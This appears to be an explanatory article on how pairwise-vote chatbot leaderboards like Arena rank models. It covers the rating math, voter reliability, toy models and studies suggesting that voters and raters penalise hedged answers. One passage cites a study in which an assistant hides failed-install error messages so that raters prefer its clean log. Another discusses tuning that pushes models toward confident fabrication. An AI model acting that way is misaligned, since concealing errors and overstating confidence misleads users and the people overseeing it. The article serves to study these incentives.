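# How pairwise preference leaderboards select against epistemic humility in chat models

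## How voting leaderboards work and what epistemic humility means

A voting leaderboard ranks AI chat models by the preferences of the people who use them. A visitor types a question, two models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer without knowing which model wrote which. A statistical model then turns many thousands of these choices into one score per chat model. The largest such leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena, and was later called LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) announced the site with about 4,700 votes on nine models. The site collected votes because people ask chat models open-ended questions, and it is very hard to write a program that grades the answers.

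Critics argue that voters prefer confident, long and neatly formatted answers to answers that express uncertainty accurately, and that developers pass this preference on to their models when they tune them to climb the ranking. The evidence for these claims is uneven. Researchers know a good deal about how length and formatting affect the votes, but much less about how expressions of doubt do.

### One battle

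Arena calls a single comparison a battle. The user enters any prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side without naming them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) describes four possible votes: one for each answer, one for "tie" and one for "both are bad". A user who cannot choose after the first pair of answers can keep chatting with both models until they can. The site reveals the names after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the reveal do not count, and neither do votes from a separate mode in which users choose the two models themselves.

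Chiang and colleagues asked voters only to compare answers because they reasoned that they could not get a large and varied crowd to apply one grading rubric consistently. Arena's *How It Works* tells voters to "decide which answer best fits your needs", without defining "better", and they need not check a fact or give a reason. On a conference poster for the platform, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". They illustrated a vote with a user who finds one answer a "wrong interpretation" and the other "Correct, well organized", then clicks for the second. The winning answer in that example is both correct and tidy, but when one answer is more correct and the other is tidier, an analyst cannot tell from the click which quality the voter went by.

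Since May 2026, some votes in the ranking have come from a second source. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment, begun that March, that turns 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena discards these battles if the user skips the vote, and counts only votes for one answer or the other, so this part of the data has no "tie" or "both are bad" votes. Arena also found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns of the chat. It added a term to its rating formula to account for each bias. Arena therefore already accepts that votes depend partly on things other than the quality of the answer, and that it can sometimes correct for these once it has measured them.

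### From votes to scores

At first Arena used the Elo system from chess, which moves points from loser to winner after every game and so gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the academic group that then ran the site, explains why it switched. A chess player improves or declines, but most models stay fixed once released, and the site holds the full record of battles. The order of the battles can then be ignored and all the scores fitted at once. The result is a Bradley-Terry rating: one score per model, chosen so that score differences predict the chance of winning. If models A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

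$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

*Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reprints Arena's notebook code, which uses a base of 10, a scale of 400 and a starting score of 1,000. These numbers are conventions from chess, and Arena calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic", but the base and scale determine the win probability that a given gap implies. If A is 100 points above B, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.56, so A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, and a gap of 400 gives odds of ten to one.

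To find the scores, a computer tries out values and asks how probable they make the votes that people actually cast. Write $p$ for the probability that the formula gives to a win for A, and let $h$ be 1 if A won and 0 if B won. The computer looks for the scores that make the sum of

$$-\left[h \log p + (1-h)\log(1-p)\right]$$

over all battles as small as possible. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Chiang and colleagues weighted the battles so that a pair of models that met often would not dominate the result, and Arena uses the same fit to adjust for measured differences in length and formatting, under the name of style control.

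The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 50 points to every model's score changes no predictions. If all the developers made their models slightly overconfident at the same time, the ranking could therefore stay exactly the same. Voting "both are bad" has little effect for the same reason. The vote is a judgement of absolute quality, but a scale built entirely from who beat whom can count it as a draw at most.

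Giving each model one score also commits the leaderboard to a strong assumption. If A beats B in 64% of battles and B beats C in 64%, the scores put A 200 points above C and predict that A will win 76% of their battles, even if the two have never been compared. This assumption is the two-option form of Luce's axiom from choice theory, which holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes to show in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that the assumption fails for models that resemble each other. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive battles, although their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Near-copies differ in only a few details, and voters who pick a winner seem to decide on those. The researchers' correction for this barely changes the leaderboard's order.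 The error falls mostly on comparisons between similar models, including those a developer makes to decide whether a new version improves on the old one.

### The ranking in late 2026

The text ranking that Arena (2026) posted on 22 November covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1,501. By the formula above, the leader should beat the tenth model in about 54% of battles and the second model, which was 7 points behind, in about 51%. The leader has a substantial advantage over models lower in the ranking. It should win 78% of battles against IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B, which scored 1,305.

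The leading models' scores are so close that even a slight preference among voters for confident wording could decide which company leads, provided that the preference was consistent and the models differed in how confidently they wrote. A trait that raised a model's win rate from 50% to 54% would add about 28 points to its score, slightly more than the gap between first place and tenth.

The sampling error is about as large as the gaps between models. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly digest of the ranking, lists the margins for the same week: plus or minus 10 points for Gemini 4 Carbon after 4,262 votes, 9 for third-placed Gemini 4 Neon after 5,555, and 3 for Claude Opus 4.6 after 84,188. First and third place are about 15 points apart, so their intervals overlap. Arena therefore prints a "rank spread" beside each model's position, which gives the best and worst ranks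 the intervals allow, and counts two models as tied when their spreads overlap. More votes shrink these margins but don't remove any bias the voters share.

Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the table, and developers can test several unreleased variants anonymously before they publish one. Arena sells model developers and other companies detailed analyses of how their models fare with its users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that annualized revenue from this service (recent income scaled up to a full year) reached $100 million in June 2026, having more than tripled since December. The French state runs its own comparison site, Compar:IA, and the data company Scale AI runs a voting leaderboard called SEAL Showdown.

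### The 2024 check on the voters

Chiang and colleagues tested early on whether voters can recognize a good answer. They drew 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then among the strongest models, and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, along with battles between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students served as the experts. They saw the prompts and answers without the models' names, checked facts with search engines and other outside sources, and spent three to five minutes on each battle before choosing the answer they preferred.

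| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Crowd agrees with expert 1 | Crowd agrees with expert 2 | Experts agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues read these figures as support for the "decent quality" of the crowd's votes. The figures do support that to some extent, but the pairings were lopsided, which makes agreement easy. The first expert preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 89.4% of the time. Leaving ties aside, someone who always voted for GPT-4-Turbo without reading the responses would have matched that expert in about 89% of battles, well above the crowd's 72.8%. The same holds for the other three comparisons between crowd and expert. The check was done when the models on the site differed widely in ability, and it can't establish how well voters separate today's top ten, where the expected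 win rates are between 50% and 54%.

The crowd gave GPT-4-Turbo fewer wins than either expert did, against both opponents. Crowd voters agreed with the experts less often than the experts agreed with each other, and Chiang and colleagues attribute this gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. So some answers won votes despite errors that a few minutes of searching would have exposed. The labels record only which answer won, so they can't confirm the natural guess that these answers were also worded more confidently.

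For the same reason, agreement on a winner does not test whether voters reward honest uncertainty. A fact-checker will pass a flat statement that is true, even if the model was guessing. And if students and the crowd both like assured prose, their shared taste appears in the table as agreement. Chiang and colleagues expected the site's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. That is a distinct group, but not obviously one that favors confident answers.

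### What it means for a model to be humble

Epistemic humility here means expressing as much uncertainty as one's chance of being wrong warrants, and no more. It doesn't depend on a modest tone, and a model that apologises in every paragraph can still be badly overconfident about its facts.

A hedge is wording that lowers the stated certainty of an answer, such as "probably", "I think" or "about 70% sure". An answer without a hedge is a flat answer. Abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know. Refusal means declining for reasons of policy or safety. Abstention and refusal can look much alike to the user, but a refusal does not indicate whether the model knows the answer.

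To distinguish the rest, suppose a user asks the easier question of when the Suez Canal opened. It opened in 1869, which is easy to confuse with 1859, when digging began.

| Kind of answer | Wording | What it reveals about humility |
|---|---|---|
| Flat and right | "It opened in 1869." | Humble if the model nearly always gets such dates right; a lucky guess if it does not |
| Flat and wrong | "It opened in 1859." | A factual error, and overconfident if the model often errs on such dates |
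| Hedged with warrant | "Probably 1869, but I may be mixing it up with another date." | Humble, coming from a model that gets about seven such dates in ten right |
| Hedged without warrant | The same sentence, word for word | Too unsure, coming from a model that gets 99 such dates in 100 right |
| Abstaining | "I don't know when it opened." | Humble if the model could only guess; unhelpful if it had good grounds for an answer |

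The two hedged answers are deliberately identical. They differ in how often the model is right when it answers questions of that sort, which a reader can't tell from the wording. Even the flat, wrong answer proves little by itself. A model whose flat answers are right 99 times in 100 will still give one wrong flat answer in every hundred without misrepresenting its confidence.

Assessing a model's confidence therefore requires looking at many answers. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of those answers that are right. If it attaches "70% sure" to 200 answers and 140 are correct, it is calibrated at that level. (Verbal hedges are harder to score, because "probably" has no agreed numerical value.) Suppose the same model gives 800 more answers without a hedge, and 792 are correct. An unhedged answer implies near certainty, and 99% of these are right, so the model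 is well calibrated there too. It has been epistemically humble throughout, even though it answered 80% of the questions without hedging.

Another model with exactly the same knowledge might say "probably" in all 1,000 answers, including the 800 where it had almost no chance of being wrong. The word would then no longer help readers find the 200 answers they should check. Such blanket hedging is also a failure of humility, though people tend to forget this, and a voter who marks the model down for it doesn't punish honesty by doing so.

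Calibration alone would not catch every version of the fault. The model is right on 932 of the 1,000 questions, so if it attached "93% sure" to every answer, its stated confidence would almost exactly match its overall record. But 93% would be too low for the 800 questions it answers reliably and far too high for the 200 it is shaky on. Humility as defined above also requires stated confidence to rise and fall with the model's actual chance of being right on each question. In practice, this means giving many answers without a hedge and hedging only when the chance of error warrants it.

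## The argument that a single vote cannot see calibration

Calibration can be measured only over many answers, but a voter comparing two models sees one answer from each and usually doesn't know the correct one. Critics say voters in this position judge an answer by how sure it sounds.

Surge AI argues that "confidence beats accuracy" when the public votes. The company sells data labelling, so it gains if developers trust free public votes less. In one of its examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, and the losing answer correctly said that they differ. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area. Surge AI says the wrong answer won because it looked more confident. It may be right, but the voter gave no reason.

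### Four premises

The full charge has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. Voters who cannot check an answer favour confident wording.
2. The rating passes this preference on, so a model gains points by sounding surer than its rivals.
3. Developers choose or train their models by the rating.
4. The resulting models show less uncertainty than their chance of being wrong warrants.

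An experiment could refute the premise about voters by showing people the same statement with and without a hedge, on questions they cannot check. If they chose the two versions equally often, or preferred the hedged one, they would have no bias against hedging to pass on to the leaderboard. Anecdotes can't settle this, because the answers differ in too many ways. In another of Surge AI's examples, a correct answer in plain prose, which noted that the rankings it cited change from year to year, lost to a false answer with attractive formatting. The voter may have disliked the caveat, liked the formatting or believed the false answer.

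Voters could favour confident wording without changing the ranking if every model hedged equally often and strongly. The preference would also matter little if hedges were rare. An analyst could test whether it affects the ranking by adding a term for hedging to the rating formula, as Arena does for length, and seeing whether any scores change.

At least some developers probably use the Arena score to pick their releases, and not only for advertising, so the premise about them seems to hold. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a finding that Meta tested 27 private variants (unreleased versions of a model) on the leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

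The premise about the resulting models needs the most careful test. A researcher would have to ask a model questions with known answers before and after tuning. If its confidence tracked its accuracy as well after tuning as before, the premise would fail. Counting hedges isn't enough, since a model that dropped only its unwarranted hedges would have improved. Training can damage calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. But those charts cover the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A to D, not its wording, and they do not isolate any effect of Arena votes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if a reward favours verbosity and confidence over accuracy, training shifts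 the model towards detailed fabrication. That supports the premise only if votes are such a reward.

Even if developers ignored Arena, its ranking would still mislead people who use it to choose a model if voters favour confident wording and the rating reflects that preference.

### How little one answer reveals

Kalai and colleagues compare a calibrated model to a weather forecaster, an analogy they take from the statistician A. P. Dawid. One rainy day can't show whether the forecaster's predictions of a 70% chance of rain are well calibrated.

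The same is true of the hedged Suez answer. The hedge is warranted if the model is right on 70% of such dates, but too cautious if it is right on 99%. Suppose a voter considers the two models equally likely, looks up the date and finds the answer correct. A correct answer is only 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4, times as likely to come from the overcautious model, so the voter can be only 59% sure that the hedge was unwarranted. Ten correct answers in a row would raise the odds to 32 to 1, but the voter has seen one, and the next battle will probably involve two other models.

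Scoring answers one at a time can still reward calibration. A weather service, for example, can score its forecaster every day under a rule that gives honest probabilities the best average result. The leaderboard also averages over thousands of votes, but the weather service knows the forecaster's stated probability and whether it rained, while a voter usually has a vague word such as "probably" and no confirmed outcome.

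Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a more general version of the problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. They assume that raters choose by a Bradley-Terry-type formula. If raters see everything that matters, enough comparisons reveal the true value of each output, apart from a constant added to all of them, and training can find the best behaviour. If raters see only part of what happened, training instead maximises how good the output looks to them. In one example, an assistant fails to install some software and hides the error messages, and the rater prefers the resulting clean log to one that shows the errors.

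The raters in this analysis have no special liking for confidence and choose sensibly given what they believe, but they are too optimistic about clean logs. Voters could make a similar mistake if they took the lack of a hedge as a sign that the model knew the answer.

Lang and colleagues mention an exception they consider unrealistic. A rater who knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly could give correct feedback without observing anything. The equivalent in a battle would be a voter who already knew each model's record on questions of that kind. Arena hides the models' names to keep brand loyalty from affecting the vote, which also hides their records.

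### A toy model

A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Two chat models give the same answer to a question, and the answer is right with probability $p$. One gives it flat and the other adds a hedge. A share $q$ of voters can tell whether the answer is right. Three more numbers describe how people vote:

- $a$ is the chance that a voter who sees that both answers are right picks the flat one.
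- $h$ is the chance that a voter who sees that both are wrong picks the hedged one, which at least carried a warning.
- $c$ is the chance that a voter who cannot tell picks the flat one.

Leaving out ties, the hedging model wins with probability

$$q\,[\,p(1-a) + (1-p)h\,] + (1-q)(1-c)$$

With the illustrative values $a = 0.7$, $h = 0.9$, $c = 0.65$, $q = 0.3$ and $p = 0.5$, the hedger wins 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 60% of the time, among voters who can tell, and 35% of the time among the rest. The two groups make up 30% and 70% of voters, so the hedger wins 42.5% of the time overall.

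A sensible model hedges only on some prompts. If this one hedges on a fifth of them and matches its twin on the rest, it wins 0.2 × 42.5% + 0.8 × 50%, or 48.5% overall. Under the rating formula, that is a deficit of about 10 points. In the November ranking that 凤凰网 reported, losing 10 points would have put Meta's Muse Wonder, in fourth place, level with the model in tenth. A developer testing the twins against each other would need about 4,400 battles before a deficit of this size was two standard errors from zero, so it is easy to miss in a single test.

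An even chance of being entirely right is plausible for a modern model's answer, because answers often contain several claims. In a post announcing a ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking, Arena reports that 87% of the claims it checked in text battles were true and that models made an average of five claims per answer. If errors were independent, about half of all five-claim answers would contain none (0.87 to the fifth power is 0.50). Errors probably cluster in hard questions, which would make the real share of error-free answers higher.

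The hedger's win rate depends on how likely the answer is to be right and on how many voters can tell:

| Chance the answer is right | No voter can tell | 30% can tell | 60% can tell | All can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 47.9% | 60.8% | 78% |
| 50% | 35% | 42.5% | 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 35% | 37.1% | 39.2% | 42% |
| 95% | 35% | 34.4% | 33.8% | 33% |

When no voter can tell whether an answer is correct, the hedger wins 35% of the time whether or not its hedge was warranted. The votes contain no information about calibration, however many Arena collects. As more voters can tell, hedges on shaky answers begin to win more often than hedges on safe ones. At $p = 0.5$, the hedger breaks even when 60% of voters can tell.

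At $p = 0.8$, the hedged answer loses even when every voter checks the facts. A one-in-five chance of error surely justifies a "probably", but four times out of five the voter will find that the flat answer was right and, under these assumptions, will usually prefer it. Checking shows the voter whether the answer was right, but not how likely it was to be right when the model gave it.

The existing checks on voters do not measure $q$. Surge AI disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed, which is about what coin tosses would produce if every vote and every review picked a side. People also disagree about taste, so neither this figure nor the crowd's agreement with experts in LMSYS's 2024 check isolates the ability to spot an error.

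The engineer Sean Goedecke argues that people can't reliably judge answers above a certain level of quality. If so, $q$ falls as models improve. If $q$ drops from 0.3 to 0.1, a model that hedges on a fifth of prompts loses 17 points instead of 10. But stronger models should also need to hedge less, and at $q = 0.1$ a model that hedged on only a tenth of prompts would lose about 9.

### Guessing in exams and guessing for votes

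Kalai and colleagues make a related and better-known argument about benchmarks with answer keys. They compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from leaving the question blank. By the same reasoning, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" may score lower than an answer containing factual errors.

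Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They compared two OpenAI models from 2025:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Right-or-wrong grading puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini. Subtracting a point for each error would reverse the order, with GPT-5-mini at about −5 points per hundred questions and o4-mini at −56. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports in its methods section that when both models were told only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini abstained on just 1.5% of questions and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower before because it abstained more, not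 because it knew less.

They propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. A penalty of 3 points sets that threshold at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%.

None of the ten benchmarks relies on human votes, and the argument doesn't apply to such votes unchanged. A grader with an answer key gives no credit for a wrong guess, but a wrong guess can win a battle if the voter misses the error. Right-or-wrong grading also scores an abstention the same as an error, whereas a voter who spots the error can give the win to the model that hedged or abstained. Humility could therefore fare better with careful voters than on an exam, but worse with careless voters.

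The proof by Kalai and colleagues also covers only abstention. They leave hedged wording aside as a harder problem. Hedging doesn't lower the score on a multiple-choice test, which has no place to record it, but it can affect a vote because the voter reads the whole answer.

The toy model yields a threshold that is loosely comparable to $t$. With the same illustrative values, if every voter can tell right from wrong, hedging gains votes when the answer has less than a 67% chance of being right. That threshold drops to 50% if 60% of voters can tell, and to about 8% if 30% can ($q = 0.3$). If fewer than about 27% can tell, hedging never gains votes. A developer who tuned purely for votes at $q = 0.3$ would get a model that answers without hedging even when it is 90% likely to be wrong.

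Arena can't announce a penalty in advance as an exam board can, because each voter applies their own. An advantage of this is that the person who asked the question may know the stakes better than any fixed penalty could reflect. Kalai and colleagues point out in the 2026 article that the harm an error does depends on the context: inventing an acronym's meaning is less harmful than misstating an elevator's capacity limit.

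### Directness as a real merit

Voters may be right to like direct answers. A correct answer without a hedge is shorter and easier to act on, and if the model almost never gets such questions wrong, the hedge is a fault. Arena makes a similar point about formatting and prose, writing that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do" because a chat model has to communicate well. It worries more that a stylish answer may hide errors, and it concedes that votes may not always reflect factual accuracy, since checking claims by hand is slow.

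This defence accounts for part of the toy model's result. A voter who has confirmed that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 gains nothing from "probably", and choosing the flat answer need not be a mistake. Setting $a$ to 0.5 removes this preference from the model. If every voter checks and $p = 0.8$, the hedger then wins 58% of the time instead of 42%. But at $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.3$ it still wins only 45.5% of the time, and hedging on a fifth of prompts still loses it about 6 points, down from 10. More than half of the original penalty therefore comes from voters who cannot tell whether the answer is right.

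Those voters also need the hedge most, since they may act on a false answer without discovering the error. Their preference for flat wording could still be a reasonable rule of thumb when two answers disagree, if flat answers are right more often than hedged ones across the site. In the toy model, though, both answers make the same claim, so choosing the flat one gains the voter nothing and penalises the model that gave the warning.

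A weak preference is enough to do this. With everything else at its original value, the hedger loses once voters who cannot tell pick the flat answer more than about 54% of the time. If those voters had no preference, the hedger would win 53% of the battles in which it hedged.

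## Experiments on whether people prefer confident wording

Most experiments on hedging measure something other than preference. Some measure trust by asking readers how likely an answer is to be right. Others measure decision quality by asking people to accept or reject an answer and recording whether they chose well. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chat models, similarly distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Whether reliance is appropriate also depends on how accurate the advice is. An Arena vote records none of this, since a voter can pick the unhedged answer because it reads better but still doubt it and check it elsewhere.

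Hedging can improve people's decisions while lowering their confidence in the answers they receive. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person, participants relied less on its wrong answers and got more questions right. According to the summary in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), they had less confidence in the hedged answers and were less willing to act on them, but their ratings of the engine's honesty and competence stayed the same. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on the ratings. If the participants had been voting on a leaderboard, the ranking would not have included their improved accuracy.

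### What raters prefer

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, came closer to testing preference itself. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and set the tone with an instruction that the raters could not see. The cautious instruction began "Respond in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and the assertive one began "Respond authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5, a second marked its errors, and a third rated how assertive it sounded. Together, the groups judged 1,500 answers, including some in which the researchers had varied the complexity of the language instead of the tone.

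The cautious answers got the lowest quality scores, and the assertive ones scored slightly above the baseline. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, so each statistically accounts for about 46% of the variation in the other. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, since a good answer may sound more assured.

The instruction also changed the content of the answers as well as the wording. When asked in the cautious tone for a sloe gin recipe, Cohere's Command 52B wrote that it knew little about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater who marks that answer down is penalising the missing recipe. Refusals rose from 3.5% of answers to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of their main analysis of errors, but the remaining cautious answers still tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The models sounded unsure because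 they were instructed to, whatever they knew, so their hedges were unrelated to the chance of error. Raters who disliked these answers were therefore not rejecting accurate uncertainty.

The results on factual errors are harder to explain away. For each type of error, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves and compared their findings with the crowd's. The crowd missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. The crowd also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the baseline answers, while the researchers found fewer, so the two groups disagreed even about which set was more accurate. The researchers concede that this comparison, which relies on their own judgement, is not strictly unbiased.

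The toy model left this effect out because both of its answers make the same claim, but in many battles the claims differ. If assertive wording hides errors, a voter may catch the mistake in the hedged answer and miss the one in the assertive answer. The assertive answer would then gain votes even from people who don't prefer confident wording and are trying to reward accuracy.

Hosking and colleagues also tested how much accuracy counts in an overall score. In a separate round with 900 answers, one group marked ten kinds of error and another gave overall scores, and the researchers estimated how far each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less. Part of this difference may be noise, because annotators agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where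 1 is perfect agreement), and inconsistent labels make any effect look smaller. Raters may also care about facts more than these estimates show but fail to notice the errors. Either way, the overall score reflects accuracy less than it reflects whether the model answered.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for hedges in four existing collections of paired texts. Developers had used these collections to train a reward model, a program that learns to predict which of two texts a rater will prefer. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners, such as "I'm certain".

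Raters also chose plain text 9% more often than text with a strengthener. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. This suggests that a model gains nothing on the leaderboard by expressing certainty and does best by not mentioning its confidence, which is what most chat models already do.

The raters' bias against hedging is small. If "9% less often" means that plain texts won 54.5% of these pairs and hedged texts 45.5%, a model that hedged on a fifth of its prompts would lose about 6 rating points, compared with 10 under the toy model's illustrative values. This estimate is rough because the paired texts differed in other ways and the hedged ones may have been worse. The reward model showed a starker pattern when Zhou and colleagues gave it openings such as "I think it's" in reply to questions about capital cities. Plain openings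 scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86, although these scores have no unit that would make them comparable with the raters' percentages.

Neither study showed people the same answer with and without a hedge, so the premise that voters prefer confident wording has still not been tested in the most direct way.

There is some evidence that people sometimes prefer moderate uncertainty to confident wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which 156 participants played the word-guessing game Codenames with a model's help. Participants who saw the model express medium uncertainty trusted it more, were more satisfied and performed better than those who saw high or low uncertainty. The result doesn't show that people prefer calibrated wording, though, because participants favoured medium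 uncertainty whether or not the advice was accurate. A developer could exploit such a preference by adding a mild hedge to every answer.

People also say they want to know how sure a model is. All eight participants interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) thought the information would be useful. One said that a confident answer that turned out wrong would make them "very mad" and would probably put them off using AI again. But in the same researchers' survey of 1,000 American users, one of the least common ways of checking an answer was to ask the chatbot how confident it was. *Why Bother Me Again?* treats the wish to hear about uncertainty as a personal preference and predicts that people who want firm answers will prefer a model that hides its uncertainty. It cites a 2023 experiment with science news in which disclosing uncertainty had no overall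 effect.

### What readers believe

The evidence on trust is stronger, partly because researchers have varied confidence while keeping more of the answer the same. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports a study of 301 people in the United States. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long superseded.

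One measure in the study is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give 50%.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence after the default explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 74.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o (mini) | 78.1% | 59.2% |

The models had useful information about which of their answers were unreliable, but most of it did not reach readers. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, partly because of the study's design. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range from low to high confidence, and the two older models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. Someone used to asking chat models easier questions would reasonably have expected better.

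In a second experiment, the explanations came in three lengths and opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For every model, each step down in stated confidence lowered readers' estimates. Longer explanations raised the estimates without helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer could therefore offset a hedge by making the explanation longer.

The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But when participants also gave their own answers, on the multiple-choice questions, they got no more of them right. Most knew too little to improve on the model. Across these experiments, participants went along with the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they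 were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model in the same cases.

So even an accurate warning didn't improve their choices, because they had no better option. An Arena voter has a second answer on the screen, and an honest hedge in the first could help the voter choose it. But switching helps only if the second answer is more likely to be right, and the voter can't tell that from its wording if the developer trained the model never to hedge.

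A more recent experiment found a smaller effect. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answers were scripted, so the results do not depend on a particular model. Some answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence stating that experts agree. Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation.

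The difference is small, but the confidence cue affected people's judgement of accuracy about as much as actual accuracy did. Correct answers also scored 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The incorrect answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight. Participants had no decision to make and saw only one answer each, which may have weakened both effects.

Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was correct and asked for new ratings. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence cue and 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. The high-confidence cue had initially raised trust, which may explain part of the larger fall. The researchers also found that a confident error damaged trust more than an unsure but correct answer did, and they suggest that designers err towards caution. This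 supports the toy model's assumption that voters who recognise a shared error tend to favour the answer that carried a warning.

Expressing confidence in numbers does not clearly solve the problem of vague wording. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) summarises earlier work by van der Bles and colleagues, who found that admitting uncertainty about a fact lowers trust only slightly, and mostly when the admission is verbal rather than a numeric range. In the screenshot experiment, however, participants initially trusted percentages less than "high" or "low" labels. The interviews suggest this may be partly because participants interpreted percentages differently. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, and one assumed that a very confident system had already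 checked its work. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

Seeing a model's stated confidence can also make readers more confident without making them much more accurate. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people. Those who saw a model's answer improved from 63% to 69% correct, and their confidence in their own answers rose from 67% to 78%. Those who also saw the model's stated confidence ended at 70% correct and 85% confident.

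### What people do with a hedge

Zhou and colleagues measured reliance with a trivia game about obscure capital cities. In the first version, 25 participants saw only the opening of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and also when it was plain, with no sign of confidence either way. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

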